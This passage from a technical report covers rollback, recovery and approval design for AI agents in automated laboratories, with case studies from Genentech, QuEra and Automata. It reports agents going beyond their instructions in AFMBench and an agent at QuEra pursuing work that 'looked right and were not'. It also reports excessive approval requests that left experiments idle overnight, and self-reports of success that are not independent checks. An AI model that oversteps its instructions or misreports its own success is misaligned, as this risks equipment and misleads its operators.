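| Dispensing | Compensation | The handler can top up a shortfall or dilute an excess, if it knows the amount | Until the next draw from the well, or until a reaction starts |
| Mixing | Neither | Dissolved substances don't separate again on their own | None |
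| Heating | Compensation by cooling, if the material tolerates the heat | The temperature can return, but an unfolded protein or a finished reaction usually can't | Until the material changes |
| Thawing | Compensation by keeping the material cold and using it soon | Refreezing forms new ice crystals and can damage proteins and cells | Minutes to hours |
| Exposing to air | Compensation for dissolved oxygen, neither for oxidised material | Bubbling nitrogen through a liquid removes oxygen but doesn't reverse oxidation | Seconds to hours, depending on the material |
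| Feeding cells | Compensation by replacing the medium | Cells start to take up and respond to what they receive | Minutes to hours |

Only moving an empty robot arm fully meets the standard for rollback, which is exact restoration of the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, explain why this is hard even for agents that work entirely with software. The agent needs a complete record of the earlier state and must be able to restore that state on its own, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Steps that handle liquids usually fail all three tests. No sensor records everything about a well, no machine can restore a well's contents, and chemical reactions can begin within seconds.

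Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 covers read-only actions. An R1 action can be undone exactly, and an R2 action can be compensated for, leaving a small, acceptable difference. R4 includes actions that the software doesn't recognise and any that disclose information to outsiders. By default, the software asks a person before any action in R2 or above. An action's class can also depend on the details of the command, and a laboratory version would need this feature. For example, raising a heater's temperature from 25 to 30 °C hardly affects a buffer, but raising it to 90 °C destroys most enzymes.

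Assigning the classes takes judgment. Sufi, with help from an AI model, rated 148 software tools that already had a draft class. He agreed with the draft on 75, chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six. Some differences came from assumptions about who might notice a change and who could reverse it. Laboratory staff would probably also disagree about how to class the thawing of an enzyme, since that depends on the enzyme and how long it has been out of the freezer.

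The classes also cover only actions that succeed as requested, not malfunctions. That is a serious limit for laboratories, where a malfunction is often the reason to undo something. A completed 120-microlitre dispense allows compensation because the excess is known. If the handler stops partway and nobody knows how much liquid left the tip, the right correction is also unknown. The same command can therefore fall into a worse class if it fails than if it succeeds.

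Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied what an agent should undo when its user changes the goal halfway through a task. They argue that an agent's flexibility depends on how many of its actions are reversible, and that better planning can't remove this limit. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it implies that adding ways to reverse or compensate for actions can help more than improving the model. Their algorithm finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new goal, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work. In tests with simulated tools, it produced results about as good as a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

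The same rule is less useful at the bench because wet steps use up their starting material. Suppose the third transfer, from A3 to A4, goes wrong. The algorithm would keep A1 to A3 and repeat the transfer into a fresh well of buffer. But A3 has already lost 100 of its 200 microlitres, so a repeat would empty it and leave that concentration out of the curve. Preparing each well with spare volume would avoid this but use more compound.

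### When undoing does harm

Some actions that seem to undo a step make things worse, and a common example is returning unused liquid to its stock. Little changes if a clean tip draws buffer and returns it at once, but a tip that has touched a well can carry traces of the well's contents back to the stock. A microlitre of enzyme in the trough of colour-forming reagent would start the reaction there, and every later well would receive reagent that had already changed colour. The handler should discard liquid from a used tip instead of returning it.

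Returning used pipette tips to their rack can cause a similar problem. UniteLabs gives an example of clean-up code that does this even if dispensing fails. This frees the pipette for the next task, but a tip may still hold liquid and has probably touched a sample. If the record lists that rack position as full, a later step could pick up the dirty tip as if it were clean. Dropping used tips into waste, or into a rack reserved for them, avoids this.

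Undoing steps in reverse order can be dangerous in chemistry. Suppose a robot turns on the cooling, starts the stirrer and then slowly adds peroxide to a flask, where it reacts and releases heat. If the temperature rises too fast, a saga would stop the addition, then the stirrer, then the cooling. Stopping the addition is right, but without stirring, unreacted peroxide can collect in one part of the flask and react all at once when the stirrer restarts. Without cooling, the heat stays in the liquid, and unreacted peroxide that can still release 100 kilojoules could warm 500 grams of a watery mixture by about 48 °C. Here the robot should normally stop the addition and keep stirring and cooling until the reaction is over.

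*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that moving a robot arm back to an earlier pose doesn't restore the earlier state of its surroundings. An arm may reach into a plate reader with an empty gripper, pick up a plate and then detect an error. If it retraces its path, the plate, which sticks out beyond the fingers, can strike the doorway. The door may also have started to close. The arm needs a new path that allows for the plate. Opening the gripper to undo the grasp could drop the plate.

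An undo function should therefore show its limits before anyone uses it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes such an interface for agents that operate ordinary software. Before a rollback, the interface lists the steps it can reverse and marks the effects that will remain. It then locks the items the agent has changed irreversibly. On a liquid handler, the list might show that the arm will return to its starting position, that the tip will go to waste and that A2 will keep an unknown amount of compound.

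### Safe-SDL's transactional protocol

*Safe-SDL* (2026), the safety framework mentioned earlier, applies the idea of a transaction to laboratory equipment. In its protocol, CRUTD, a single action passes through five stages called create, read, undergo, test and do, followed by a confirmation. In *UniLabOS*, the same letters stand for five separate operations on the laboratory's materials and records. The two meanings are easy to confuse because *Safe-SDL* cites UniLabOS as a system that uses its protocol.

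*Safe-SDL* aims for atomic execution, in which an action happens either completely or not at all. The table shows how each phase applies to the first transfer of the dilution.

| Phase | What happens | What a failure leaves to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The agent requests 100 microlitres from A1 to A2, and the software logs the request with the agent's reasons | Nothing has moved |
| Read | The software reserves the wells and the pipette, and saves the current sensor readings | Only the reservations |
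| Undergo | A digital twin simulates the whole transfer | Only the simulated state |
| Test | The software compares the simulation with the laboratory's safety limits | Nothing has moved |
| Do | The handler carries out the transfer, and a large deviation from the prediction stops it | Liquid may be in A1, A2 and the tip |
| Confirm | Sensors check the result, and the software releases the reservations if it is within tolerance | The liquid is already in A2, or somewhere else |

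Until the test phase ends, the software can cancel the request and release the wells without changing the plate, much as a database can cancel a transaction before committing it. The only loss is time, which matters if thawed enzyme is sitting on the deck.

After that, atomic execution is no longer possible for most steps. If the handler stops after dispensing 60 microlitres, the transfer is incomplete but has already moved liquid. *Safe-SDL* prescribes "appropriate rollback" after a failure, but its description of the abort phase doesn't specify what that means once liquid has moved. The saved sensor readings may help someone work out what happened, but they can't reverse the transfer. Of the steps in the earlier table that change anything physical, only moving an empty arm could reliably achieve atomic execution. For dispensing, the abort phase would need a compensating step that someone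 has written in advance. For mixing, it could only stop and report the failure.

The reservations can still be useful after a failure. If the software releases well A2 when the transfer aborts, another agent can draw from it before anyone knows what it contains. Keeping the well reserved until someone has measured or discarded its contents would stop the error from spreading. Korth and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in databases, where a transaction is much harder to undo once other transactions have read its data.

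The protocol's main strength is that it can reject a bad action before there is anything to undo. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The digital twin predicts that this would make the temperature jump to 300 °C, so the software refuses the command. The agent then plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software allows it. The example doesn't name the reaction, so it gives little idea of how accurate such predictions are. *Safe-SDL* advises conservative assumptions for new reactions until someone has measured how much heat they release.

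The confirm phase also depends on the right measurement. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made both the intended product and a ring-shaped by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry didn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next reactions and ended with a complex mixture. The step would have passed a confirm phase that relied on the same instrument, and no later compensation could easily have separated the mixture. The remedy was to add NMR, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass.

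### Rolling back only the record

Many laboratory programs have a rollback function that changes only the stored data. PyLabRobot, an open-source library for controlling liquid handlers, keeps a volume tracker for each well and tip and a tip tracker for each rack position and pipette channel. When a script sends a command to draw liquid, the trackers store the change as pending. The library commits the change if the machine reports success and rolls it back if the machine reports an error.

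Restoring the record is correct when the error comes before anything moves, for example because the machine rejects the command. After a partial draw, the restored record is wrong, as in the interrupted UniLabOS transfer described earlier. PyLabRobot's function keeps the trackers consistent with the machine's reports, as its designers intended. It cannot move the liquid back, so a programmer who reads "rollback" as a physical undo will make a mistake.

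Lists of completed work can also leave out steps that were partly done. UniteLabs recommends recording each phase of a workflow as it finishes, so that a later run can skip it. If the third phase, dispensing, fails halfway, the list contains only the first two. UniteLabs treats the instrument's state after the second phase as the starting point for manual recovery. But some wells may already contain liquid, and restarting the whole third phase would fill them twice.

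A checkpoint is a verified state in a workflow from which work can resume. *Physical AI* recommends basing checkpoints on verified physical outcomes. In the dilution, a good checkpoint would be correct dye readings for all nine wells, not just a finished dilution script. The material also has to remain usable until work resumes. A sealed plate of diluted compound may last for hours in a refrigerator, but after the handler adds enzyme, the plate's contents change every minute.

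Software can always return a language model to an earlier point in its conversation, but this can also give the agent a false record of the experiment. If that point comes before a dispense, the agent's context no longer includes the dispense, and the agent may order a duplicate even though no reply went missing. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, which keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict retries after a checkpoint is restored. A laboratory would need to keep such a record outside the agent's memory, and the orchestrator would have to check it before every wet step.

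Few agent systems offer much help with undoing a step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. These mechanisms correct an agent's stored facts, compensate for a half-finished task or reverse effects in the outside world, and the last kind was rarer still. According to the survey, an agent can't trace the consequences of a bad record unless it stored the links between them when it acted.

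### Restarting dry steps

Dry steps are much easier to repeat. If a simulation crashes after six hours, the software can restart it from a saved state, and the failed attempt wastes only computing time.

Custodian, a tool that materials scientists use to supervise long calculations, automates much of this work. It runs a calculation and a set of error handlers, each of which checks for a known problem. If a handler finds one, it changes the input, for example by choosing a more stable numerical method, and Custodian runs the calculation again. AiiDA, a workflow manager for computational science, saves the state of running workflows and records the inputs and outputs of every calculation. Its standard restart workflow also uses error handlers. It makes up to five attempts by default and stops earlier if two in a row fail because of errors that no handler covers.

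These restarts are safe for equipment and materials, but they can affect accuracy. A handler may get a calculation to finish by loosening a setting, which may make the result less precise than others in the same data set. AiiDA keeps the changed input with the result, so someone can find the change later. A laboratory should also check that the settings are comparable before ranking candidates.

A similar restart rule can work for a robot's control software. Möller and colleagues restart a failed campaign automatically unless the fault is certain to recur, as with a configuration error or an impossible recipe. Their software identifies a repeated fault by the type of error and the device. It ignores the error message, because the volumes and times in it would make every fault look new. It also saves the count of repeated faults, so restarting the server doesn't reset the count. But a restart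 can't restore a sample that was in the machine when the campaign stopped.

Rerunning a computation no longer undoes a mistake once its result has triggered a physical step. Suppose a simulation ranks a compound first because of a wrong setting, and the orchestrator uses the laboratory's last 50 milligrams of an ingredient to make it. Repeating the simulation takes an hour, but the ingredient is gone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, make the same distinction between digital rollback and physical compensation. A software test can return to a saved state and try a different branch, but after a physical action, people and machines can only repair the consequences or respond to them.

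Gray's idea of postponing real actions fits the boundary between calculation and wet-lab work well. The orchestrator can hold a wet-lab step until the calculation has finished, passed its checks and received a fixed version number. Until then, error handlers can run as often as necessary. If someone corrects the calculation after the synthesis, the record still shows which version the synthesis used.

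### Continue, repair, discard or hold

When a wet step may have failed, the laboratory has to decide what to do with the sample. Let *p* be the chance that the sample is bad. Let *R* be the cost of discarding it and starting again, and *L* the loss from continuing with a bad one. *L* includes wasted reagents, misleading follow-up experiments and the eventual repeat. Continuing costs *pL* on average. Discarding costs *R* whether the sample was bad or not. Discarding is therefore cheaper when

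*p* > *R*/*L*

Suppose a restart costs $50 (*R*) and continuing with a bad row costs $400 (*L*). Discarding the row and restarting is worthwhile only if the probability that the row is bad exceeds *R*/*L*, which is 12.5%. If *R* is larger than *L*, discarding is never worthwhile. For a patient's only tissue sample, *R* is so large that the laboratory should keep the sample even if it is probably damaged.

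Suppose a sensor raises an alarm during one transfer. With the error rates from the earlier illustration, there is about a 32% chance that the transfer is bad. Continuing would cost $129 on average, so discarding the row for $50 is better. This assumes a failure rate of 0.5% per step, but discarding would be better at any rate above about 0.15%.

A cheap check can be better than either option. Suppose the handler finishes the row and the reader then measures the dye, which costs $4. This measurement detects 90% of bad rows and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones.

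| Result of the dye reading | How often, after an alarm | Chance that the row is bad | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 30% | 96% | Discard |
| Normal | 70% | 4.6% | Continue |

This plan costs about $32 on average, counting the reading, the discarded rows and the few bad rows that the laboratory misses. That is $18 less than discarding immediately. The calculation assumes that the dye reading and the first sensor make independent errors.

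Repair makes sense when the laboratory knows what went wrong and can still try to correct it. Suppose a repair costs *K*, including a check afterwards, and works with probability *s*. If a failed repair leads to a restart costing *R*, the average cost of trying the repair first is *K* + (1 − *s*)*R*. This is less than *R* when *K* < *sR*. If a restart costs $50, a $10 correction with an 80% chance of success is worth trying, because 80% of $50 is $40, which is more than $10.

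Sometimes the laboratory can correct the record rather than the liquid. If the dye shows that every well after A1 is 5% too dilute, the software can fit the curve to the measured concentrations instead of the intended ones. The row is then usable if it still covers the range around the midpoint. This wouldn't help if the fault had changed the enzyme or contaminated the wells, because correcting the concentrations wouldn't account for either problem.

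The rule assumes that a new row will probably be good. If a badly seated tip rack caused the failure, the next row will fail too, and the laboratory will keep paying *R* until someone fixes the rack. The rule also measures every cost in money, so it shouldn't decide whether to continue with a reaction that might injure someone. An estimate of *L* is often little more than a guess, but a rough estimate is enough when *p* is far from the threshold.

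Holding a sample while a person investigates is often the cautious choice. A few hours may do almost no harm to a sealed plate in a refrigerator. In the example, however, even a perfect diagnosis would save only $16. If someone could tell for certain whether the row was bad, the laboratory would restart only the 32% of rows that were, at an average cost of $16, which is $16 less than the plan with the dye reading. If thawed enzyme on the deck loses $10 of its value every hour, waiting more than about an hour and a half costs more than a diagnosis could save.

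Wang and colleagues require every hold in their testing method to have a condition that ends it, a deadline and an instruction for what happens if the deadline passes. The instruction can reject the action, pass it to a person or leave it unresolved, but it cannot let the original action go ahead without a new decision. When a hold ends, the software must also repeat all its checks instead of resuming under the old approval. This is good advice for a laboratory, where the plate may have moved and the reagents may have warmed during the hold.

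Some materials keep changing while the software waits for an answer. Cells cool and dry out on the deck, a drop can fall from a waiting tip, and peroxide can go on reacting. Blocking an action isn't enough in these cases, so the instruction at the deadline has to name a physical action. For instance, the arm can return the cells to the incubator, or the handler can empty the tip into waste. If the enzyme reaction is already under way, the handler may be able to add a stop solution, such as an acid that inactivates the enzyme. That ends the reaction early, but the colour often stays stable long enough to be read later.

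## How well do AI agents diagnose and repair failed steps?

Whether to repair, discard or hold a sample depends on what went wrong. During the day, a technician can look at the deck to find out, but at night an agent may have only an error code, the orchestrator's record and perhaps a camera picture.

### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose the liquid handler is about to make the third transfer of the dilution, from A3 to A4. It lowers a clean tip into A3 and stops, because the liquid surface is about 3 millimetres lower than expected from the record. The well seems to hold 100 microlitres instead of 200.

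The agent first has to establish what state the wells are in. The handler checks for the liquid surface before it draws, so the failed step took no liquid from A3 and added none to A4. The sensor may be wrong, but the agent can test it on A4, which should still hold 100 microlitres of plain buffer. If the sensor reads A4 correctly, the shortfall in A3 is probably real.

Then the agent has to find the cause. A3 should have received 100 microlitres of buffer when someone prepared the plate, and another 100 microlitres of diluted compound from A2. One of these is missing, but the level in A3 is the same either way. The level in A2 depends on which one is missing, so the agent can measure it with another clean tip.

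| Volume in A2 | Likely cause | Repair | What happens if the agent picks the other repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 microlitres | The second transfer drew air | Repeat the transfer | A3 contains buffer and no compound |
| 100 microlitres | Nobody put buffer in A3 | Add 100 microlitres of buffer and mix | A2 is empty, and A3 is at 50 micromolar instead of 25 |

The dye readings at the end of the row show whether the repair worked. If the volume in A2 fits neither cause, or the sensor misreads A4, the agent should leave the plate alone and call a person.

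A low or missing response can mean that a step failed, but *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that it can also be a valid negative result or an ambiguous measurement, and that telling these apart requires an independent physical reference. The paper recommends declaring in advance, for each operation, whether an agent can safely look again, whether it can compensate for a mistake, and whether every attempt uses up sample. *BioAgent* (2026), which describes a robot that learns laboratory procedures, distinguishes retrying a step from restoring the conditions it needs. In the example, repeating the transfer from A2 is a retry, while adding the missing buffer restores a condition for the third transfer.

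### Bubbles at Genentech and Tetsuwan

In August 2026, when Anthropic opened the preview of its driver standard, MHS, several companies described repairs made by agents. The agent in the cases below was Claude, and all of these companies have an interest in the standard's success.

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a common test for the amount of protein in a sample. The agent had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of the protein albumin, with an expert's transfer on the same plate as the reference. According to noze, the agent settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin, and Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable. The remaining error was about eleven times as large for albumin as for water. The agent also recovered without help when the liquid handler failed to pick up a tip or to detect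 liquid.

The agent had more trouble with bubbles. When a bubble caused an error, the agent tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that the agent had mistaken the errors for software failures. Genentech's researchers explained the physical cause and told the agent to move to a clean well and mix less. It followed that advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

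Retrying was a reasonable first response, since many laboratory faults are brief. But each failed retry makes a brief fault less likely. Suppose, for example, that 80% of liquid-detection errors are brief faults that a retry clears nine times in ten, and 20% come from foam, which a retry clears one time in ten. The chance that foam is the cause then rises from 20% to 69% after one failed retry and to 95% after two. A limit of one or two retries would therefore have prevented most of the damage at Genentech, even if the agent had never identified foam as the cause.

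Tetsuwan Scientific, which builds automated biology laboratories, had a similar problem while testing creek water for pollution. A camera detected bubbles in a tube of shared reagents that a robot arm was holding. According to noze, the system looked for other devices on the network and sent a message proposing to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. This repair makes sense because spinning drives bubbles out of a liquid. noze doesn't report whether anyone approved the spin or whether it worked.

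At Tetsuwan, the system only had to choose a remedy because the camera had already identified the bubbles, whereas the agent at Genentech had to infer them from the handler's errors. A laboratory may therefore gain as much from a better sensor or a clearer error message as from a better model.

### The missing rack at Automata

Automata says misplaced labware causes most of its robot arm's errors, and it demonstrated a recovery from one such error. The arm went to collect a rack of tubes that wasn't there. Most scheduling software would have stopped and waited for an operator, but Automata's software, LINQ, passed the error to the agent. Cameras on the bench confirmed that the rack was missing, and the agent sent back a plan to pick up the rack from the centrifuge, place it on the scanner and repeat the scan. LINQ assessed the plan and carried it out, and the run continued after a second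 camera check.

This demonstration covers one fault, and Automata doesn't report how many attempts it made. It shows that the whole sequence can work without a person, but not how often it does. The fault was also easy to diagnose and repair, because the rack was in view and moving it back restored the intended layout. A camera can't show whether the centrifuge had already spun the tubes or how long they had been at room temperature. If either could affect the samples, the agent would need to check the centrifuge's log before resuming.

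Ordinary software handled much of the recovery. LINQ flagged the failure, checked the plan and controlled the arm, while the agent diagnosed the problem and listed the actions to take. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly attributes much of the actual autonomy of automated laboratories to schedulers, calibrated instruments and specialised error handling.

### Relocking a laser at QuEra

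The best-documented pilot took place at QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency, and a feedback system "locks" it there. A bump or a change in temperature can break the lock and stop the machine. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that switching the feedback back on may not help, because the laser can settle at several stable frequencies, called modes, and it still looks locked when it is in the wrong one.

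Four QuEra specialists had spent two to three weeks (several months, according to noze) writing a recovery script that handled only the failures they had thought of. The company then gave the problem to Claude, with a test laser to experiment on. As noze describes it, four copies of the model worked in a loop. One suggested an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. The loop ran hundreds of times overnight. The old script followed the same steps every time, but the new one reads the instruments before choosing a repair. For example, if the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls.

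In the final test, QuEra's team disturbed the laser in seven ways, a hundred times each, and gave the script no information about what they had done. The figures for the old script and the development run come from noze.

| Method | Laser back on target | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | No figure given | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Earlier script | 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Agent's script, during development | 96% | About 6 seconds |
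| Agent's script, final test | 695 of 700 (99.3%) | 0.9 to 14 seconds |

The result is strong evidence that the script works on this laser. The same condition of the test rig caused all five misses, and the laser was back on target before the next trial each time. But the 99.3% gives each kind of disturbance equal weight, and a working laser may experience far more of one kind than another. The laser also lost its mode on its own 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically every time. If those faults are typical, the true failure rate is probably below about 7%. QuEra (2026) credits these recoveries to the AI agent in its press release. The longer account says only that they were automatic, so it isn't clear which version of the software made them.

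The 700 trials tested a script that runs without the agent, so they don't measure how well an agent diagnoses faults. noze reports that in the pilot, Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware because its understanding of the equipment came from the software. A laser systems engineer at QuEra also stopped the agent more than once from spending effort on things that "looked right and were not".

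### Checking success from outside

QuEra's script reports success only if a signal from an optical cavity shows that the laser is locked and a separate measurement of its absolute wavelength shows that it is in the right mode. With the cavity signal alone, the script could have reported success for a laser locked in the wrong mode. It reported no false successes in the 700 trials, which suggests a false-success rate below about 0.4% under similar conditions.

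An agent's own report that a repair worked is usually not an independent check, because it rests on the same readings and diagnosis as the repair. If the agent mistakes an air bubble for a software failure, it may treat the end of the error messages as proof that the repair worked, even though the next draw of liquid could still contain air. Asking the agent to check again won't help much unless the second check uses new evidence, such as the weight of the dispensed liquid.

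Outside confirmation matters even when an agent has made a real improvement. QuEra also had Claude tune the twelve settings of the laser's feedback system. noze reports that the error the agent was trying to reduce fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, a tenfold improvement on the specialist's settings. The specialist then retuned the laser without seeing the agent's result, and the team compared the two on an instrument the agent could not access. The agent's settings matched the specialist's over most of the range and removed a disturbance near 220 kilohertz that he had missed. On a measure related to the spread of the laser's frequency, the agent's settings gave 21 kilohertz and the specialist's gave 58, a 2.8-fold improvement.

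The tenfold and 2.8-fold figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things and the specialist had retuned the laser in between. The 2.8-fold figure is more useful to a customer because it better reflects the noise that the atoms experience. In another test, the laser held its lock unattended for about 19 hours with the agent's settings. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost lock about 30 times in that period.

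### Tests with known answers

Pilots show what can happen in a working laboratory, but measuring how often an agent succeeds requires a controlled test with known faults or known correct answers. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends reporting missed faults, wrongly accepted results, requests for human help, recovery times and lost samples. QuEra gives several of these figures for its script, but the accounts described here give none for the live agents at Genentech, Tetsuwan and Automata.

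*AutoLabs* measures how well agents correct mistakes in their own plans. A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had agents write instructions for a liquid handler called Big Kahuna and compared them with experts' instructions. The five experiments ranged from eight simple calibration samples to a timed series of reactions on several plates. The team ran each of 20 versions of the system ten times per experiment, for a total of 1,000 runs.

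The versions differed in how they checked their work. In a guided check, the model answered specific questions about known kinds of mistake, such as whether it had used the right set of vials. In an unguided check, it reviewed the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times.

| Kind of check | Effect on the list of steps | Effect on the chemical amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | Fewer missing or wrong steps | Less improvement than unguided checks in versions without a reasoning model |
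| Unguided | Slightly worse, mainly because of needless extra additions of water | Errors fell by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others |

The unguided checks always used a reasoning model, o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, so some of their advantage may come from the better model and not from the open-ended review. Replacing the ordinary model, GPT-4o, with o3-mini throughout had an even larger effect, reducing errors in the amounts by 75% in single-agent systems and 83% in multi-agent systems. Both models are old, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

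Some of the errors would be hard to find by rereading. For one experiment, the agent had to enter "28% ammonia" into a calculation tool to get the correct concentration of a solution. It entered "ammonia", and the tool returned the wrong value. Repeating the calculation with the same entry would give the same value, and the resulting instruction would look normal. Agents also left out a cooling step about half the time when the description of the experiment didn't mention it.

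*AutoLabs* tests written plans before any equipment runs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) comes closer to testing repair during a run, although its agents used software tools rather than laboratory machines. In each of 1,920 trials, the researchers introduced either one fault at a chosen step or, for comparison, no fault. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message, and the fourth produced none.

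Whether the agents noticed a fault depended on whether it came with an error message. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than non-reasoning versions of the same models but took more actions, and they recovered no more often overall. The study counted a recovery only if the agent reached the result that the same model reached without a fault, allowing for normal variation between runs.

If the same pattern holds in laboratories, agents will be most useful for faults that machines already report, such as a missing rack, and much less useful when a liquid handler dispenses too little but records the step as complete. An agent can search for that kind of fault only if a sensor or control produces an unexpected reading. This would also explain why nearly all the published demonstrations begin with an alarm.

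A repair may also fail for reasons outside the agent's control. If a tip rack is bent, for example, no choice of commands will seat the tips properly. *Alpha* (2026) describes a test system meant to separate such failures from the agent's own mistakes. The system introduces faults into a simulated robot's vision, movements and data while a language model plans the robot's actions. Its premise is that a failure counts against the model only if a competent controller could have coped with the same fault. Tests on real equipment could make a similar comparison by giving an expert the same alarm, readings and commands as the agent.

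A repair also has to be safe. *Safe-SDL* reports significant safety failures by language models on LabSafety Bench, a benchmark of laboratory safety. Stronger models released since then may do better. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how safely an agent would act in a laboratory, because a written question describes the situation, while an agent at work has to recognise it from a temperature curve or a blurred photograph.

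### A live agent or a fixed script

QuEra and Automata used the same model. QuEra's agent wrote a recovery script that now runs without the agent, while Automata's control software calls its agent each time something goes wrong.

A fixed script is much easier to test. QuEra can use exactly the program that went through the 700 trials, and an engineer can read every line. A test of a live agent applies to one model with one set of instructions, and the laboratory would have to repeat it after changing either. A script is also fast. Some of the laser's faults took only 0.9 seconds to clear, which leaves little time for a language model to reason about each step. Anthropic likewise recommends code files for operations that are long or too fast for an agent to direct live.

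A script covers only the situations its author prepared for. QuEra criticised its earlier script for this, and the new one has the same limit in principle, although the agent could try hundreds more cases than the specialists had time for. When QuEra wanted to use a second wavelength, the agent had to work out new settings, which took one night.

A live agent can deal with a situation that nobody has written a rule for, such as a rack left in the centrifuge at Automata. Live agents also suit work that is slow enough for them to follow. At the University of Washington, an agent watches the curves from a qPCR machine and stops the machine at the right moment. QLab, at the University of Maryland, describes an agent that wrote and ran its own calibration experiments on trapped ions. Software checked the agent's commands against set limits before they ran, and operators gave it some guidance.

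Live agents are less predictable than scripts and can quickly repeat a bad idea, as one did at Genentech, but a script can repeat a bad idea too. If someone had saved that agent's first response to bubbles as a script, every later run would have stirred the foam again. Laboratories should test a repair before saving it, both on the fault it is meant to fix and on faults that look similar.

noze concludes that in all the pilots the agent's job is to produce a fixed program and then leave. That is too broad. QuEra itself says that its tuning process still uses a live agent, and Automata's recovery depends on one.

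The two designs work well together. A tested script can handle common faults, a live agent can investigate those the script doesn't recognise, and a person can take over when the agent finds no cause or its repair fails. QuEra's script missed about 0.7% of the faults in its test. At that rate, there is about a one-in-four chance that it would miss at least one of 43 faults. The script has to detect its own failures, as QuEra's did in all five of its misses, because a script that reported success in the wrong mode would not pass the problem on.

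### When to call a person

During the QuEra pilot, the agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. The team accepted these delays. According to noze, it commented that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

Waiting overnight is easy to defend when the equipment is expensive. The test laser and its instruments were worth about $700,000, so if a lost night costs $1,000, waiting is worthwhile whenever the action has more than a one-in-700 chance of destroying them. Waiting would almost never be worthwhile for an action that could at worst waste a $50 plate. The difficulty is that the agent has to know whether an action could destroy equipment or only waste a plate.

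The Genentech and QuEra pilots suggest that agents often misjudge which actions need approval. At QuEra, Claude waited for approval of actions that it rated as only slightly risky. At Genentech, it repeated an action that was making a foam problem worse, presumably because a retry looked harmless. Making the agent more cautious in general would have lengthened the delays at QuEra and might not have prevented the foam at Genentech, since a retry seldom seems to need permission.

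Agents may also go beyond what people asked for. In AFMBench (2025), a benchmark in which agents operate an atomic force microscope, agents departed from their instructions in some cases. The microscope scans a surface with an extremely fine tip, so a single unrequested movement can break the tip or scratch the sample.

It is therefore better for people to decide in advance which actions need approval, as the researcher in the Toronto campaign did. For the dilution, an agent might be allowed to take photographs, measure liquid levels with clean tips and retry a failed draw once. It would need permission to use the last of the compound or to move a plate that is not in its recorded position. While it waits, it can work on another plate if the first one is stable.

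Such limits can replace approval, as they did in QuEra's tuning runs. The agent tried about 12,500 combinations of settings, far too many for a person to approve one by one. The system detected every combination that broke the lock and went back to the previous settings, and none of them made the laser jump to another mode. This was possible because the team could detect a bad setting quickly and reverse it. A lab can seldom do either with a bad dispense, so an agent that handles liquids needs tighter limits.

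Asking a person for help doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. In part of the *AutoLabs* study, three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answered the agent's questions. For the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than when the agent received a standard reply telling it to use its best judgment. An expert in the equipment improved most of the procedures but overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands and cap settings on the wrong plate. *AutoLabs* suggests that such details are easy to miss when someone is concentrating on the chemicals.

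A message that an agent sends at night should allow for a reader who is half asleep and may quickly say yes to "Liquid low in A3, may I continue?" A more useful message would give the measured levels in A2, A3 and A4, the two possible causes, what the agent has already tried, and how long the plate can wait.

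## What protects people and equipment when the checks fail?

The laboratory still has to be safe if nobody answers the agent's message or the agent never notices the problem. Protection against injury, fire and collision therefore can't depend on the agent or the orchestrator, because both run on ordinary computers, which can crash, lose their connection or act on a wrong record.

### Layers that work without the agent

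Suppose a robot slowly adds peroxide to a heated flask in a fume hood, while an arm behind a gate carries vials to and from the hood. An interlock is one of several layers that can protect people and equipment here. It blocks or stops a dangerous action without relying on the planning software.

| Layer | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The syringe holds too little peroxide to overheat the flask | Someone fits a larger syringe |
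| Interlock | Opening the gate stops the arm | Someone tapes down the gate switch |
| Local controller | A thermostat with its own probe turns off the heater at 80 °C | The probe slips out of the flask |
| Watchdog timer | The heater turns off if the control computer is silent for ten seconds | The program is stuck but still sends its signal |
| Emergency stop | A red button stops the arm | Nobody is there to press it |
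| Ventilation and containment | The hood removes vapour, and a shield catches fragments | Someone stores solvent in the same hood |
| Human response | An alarm calls a person or the fire service | Help arrives too late |

The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety*, a guide for researchers, calls for mechanical stops that hold at the robot's full speed and load, and for emergency stops that override every other function. It allows alarms and warning lights only to supplement the main protection. It also rules out automatic restarts after a power cut. In an automated laboratory, an orchestrator might otherwise reconnect and resume its queue while someone is reaching past the arm.

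A software emergency stop like the one in the Toronto campaign may be enough for an LC-MS, but a moving arm needs a stop that works even if the software has crashed.

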